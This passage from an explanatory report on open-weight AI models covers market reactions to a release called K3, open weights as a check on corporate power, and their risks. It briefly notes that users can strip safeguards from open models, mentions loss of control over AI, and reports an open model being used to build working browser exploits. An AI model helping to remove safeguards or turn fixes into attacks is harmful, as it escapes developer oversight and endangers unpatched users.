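K3 also used more tokens than most models to do the same work. On a standard set of tests, it cost 29 percent less to run than GPT-5.6 Sol but more than three times as much as Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

The largest losses fell on other Chinese developers, including Zhipu, which had offered the best open model until then, and MiniMax, whose shares fell by 17 percent. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish models but have other large businesses, barely moved. This fits Taboga's argument that a new open model mainly threatens companies that sell little else. An open release may therefore drive out some laggards while it brings in others.

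Taboga doesn't treat these price changes as effects of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chipmakers while fighting between the United States and Iran flared up again. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which seem to have been wrong in January 2025.

A few days after K3's launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it, and Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash. No public evidence supports some commentators' suspicion that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve for such moments. Neither company could have trained a model from scratch in a few days, so K3 could only have affected when they released these models. An earlier release could still matter for safety if it shortened the final tests.

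It would be too soon to see K3's effect on compute spending. Anthropic buys much of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so a change of plan in July 2026 might not show up in its results until late 2027.

### A check on power that nobody can recall

Supporters see open weights as protection against a few companies controlling AI. In July 2026 a large coalition, including Nvidia and most American AI laboratories, said in a joint letter that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid dependence on one supplier. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer later decides. It can also run a Chinese model on its own machines without sending any data to China. Some customers already use the threat of leaving as leverage with their suppliers, and the start-up Lindy reportedly did leave, moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saving several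 million dollars.

This protection is weaker against a leader that stays ahead. An open model from four months ago limits what the leader can charge for ordinary work, but it doesn't help anyone who needs the best system available. The protection also depends on somebody continuing to pay for new open models, and Meta's turn away from Llama shows that a company can stop when its interests change. China's central and local governments help sustain some open developers by funding computing centres and giving companies vouchers for compute. When a subsidised developer publishes its weights, it shares part of that subsidy with the whole world, including its government's foreign rivals.

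The main objection to open weights is that a release is permanent. As *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains, people who download a model can copy, change and share it where the developer can't monitor or control it. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can repair it or block an abusive customer, but users of an open model can remove its safeguards and ignore any later repair.

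Open models can have dangerous abilities close to those of closed models. When OpenAI tested its larger gpt-oss model in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical biological knowledge that could help someone cause harm. Other leading open models did about as well, so withholding gpt-oss alone would have done little to limit access to such knowledge. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported using the open model GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks on users who hadn't yet received the update, at about $1,000 per attack.

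Misuse of this kind is a separate danger from the loss of control in Gan's model, but open weights affect both. They increase the number of places where someone might run a dangerous system carelessly, and they limit how long leading developers can usefully withhold one. If a leader delays a model for a year to make it safer and an equally capable open model appears after four to seven months, much of the delay achieves nothing.

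However, a pause by the leaders would also slow the open developers to the extent that they depend on copying the leaders' models and methods. Their small training budgets make some dependence plausible. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's own technical advances suggest that it isn't complete, and a long pause would give both companies time to reduce it.
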